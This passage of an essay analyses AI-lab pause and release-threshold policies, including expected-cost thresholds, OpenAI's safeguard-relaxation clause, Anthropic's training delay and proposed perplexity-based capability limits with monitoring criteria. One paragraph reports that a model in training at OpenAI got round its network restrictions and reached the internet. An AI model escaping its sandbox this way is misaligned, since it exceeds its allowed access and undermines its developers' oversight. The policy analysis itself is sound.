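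The expected-cost rule gives some support for making a pause depend on the developer's lead, because a pause averts little harm if a rival will soon release a similar model anyway. But the threshold should rise gradually as the harm a pause would avert shrinks. In the running example, where a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the review body's best threshold rises from −0.16 to 0.19 if a pause would avert only half the harm, and the body would still halt 42% of safe models. If a pause would avert only 1% of the harm, the threshold rises to 2.15, and the body should still halt models that score above it. A policy that rules out a pause below a certain lead ignores the strength of the evidence, whereas the expected-cost rule would allow a pause if the evidence were strong enough.

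The new policy also depends on a judgement that outsiders can't easily check, because each company knows more about its own unreleased models than about anyone else's. If every developer reasons this way, none has a reason to pause in a close race, as in Tan's model of two rivals. The old promise avoided this problem only if the company would have kept it while competitors pulled ahead.

OpenAI's framework has a similar clause that lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions make the clause harder to misuse than a test of which company is ahead, which would rely on a company's estimate of its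 lead rather than on a public release.

On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI got round its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on a safety policy that the company published in November. In the policy, OpenAI said that it now requires safety cases during training and accepted that this would slow its releases. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said that the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

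Anthropic delayed a model without any specific warning. At the end of November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the first stage of training its next frontier model would start at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that he was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety-related projects. A company can therefore still pause when its policy no longer obliges it to. But Anthropic stated no threshold, so outsiders can't say what evidence would have made the delay longer or shorter, or classify it as a hit or a false alarm.

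On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people. As NDTV Profit summarises the proposal, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, which would be easier to measure than most dangerous abilities. If all developers shared a threshold, none would fall behind by stopping alone.

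Perplexity measures general ability, however, and a capable model can be safe. If perplexity separates dangerous from safe models poorly, a strict threshold will hold back many safe models and a lenient one will let dangerous ones through. Developers would also need to agree on how strong the evidence for a safeguard must be before anyone may continue. OpenAI suggests focusing the criteria for passing the first threshold on how well people can monitor a model. This would require a tolerable miss rate for the monitors and a limit on how often they may interrupt harmless work.
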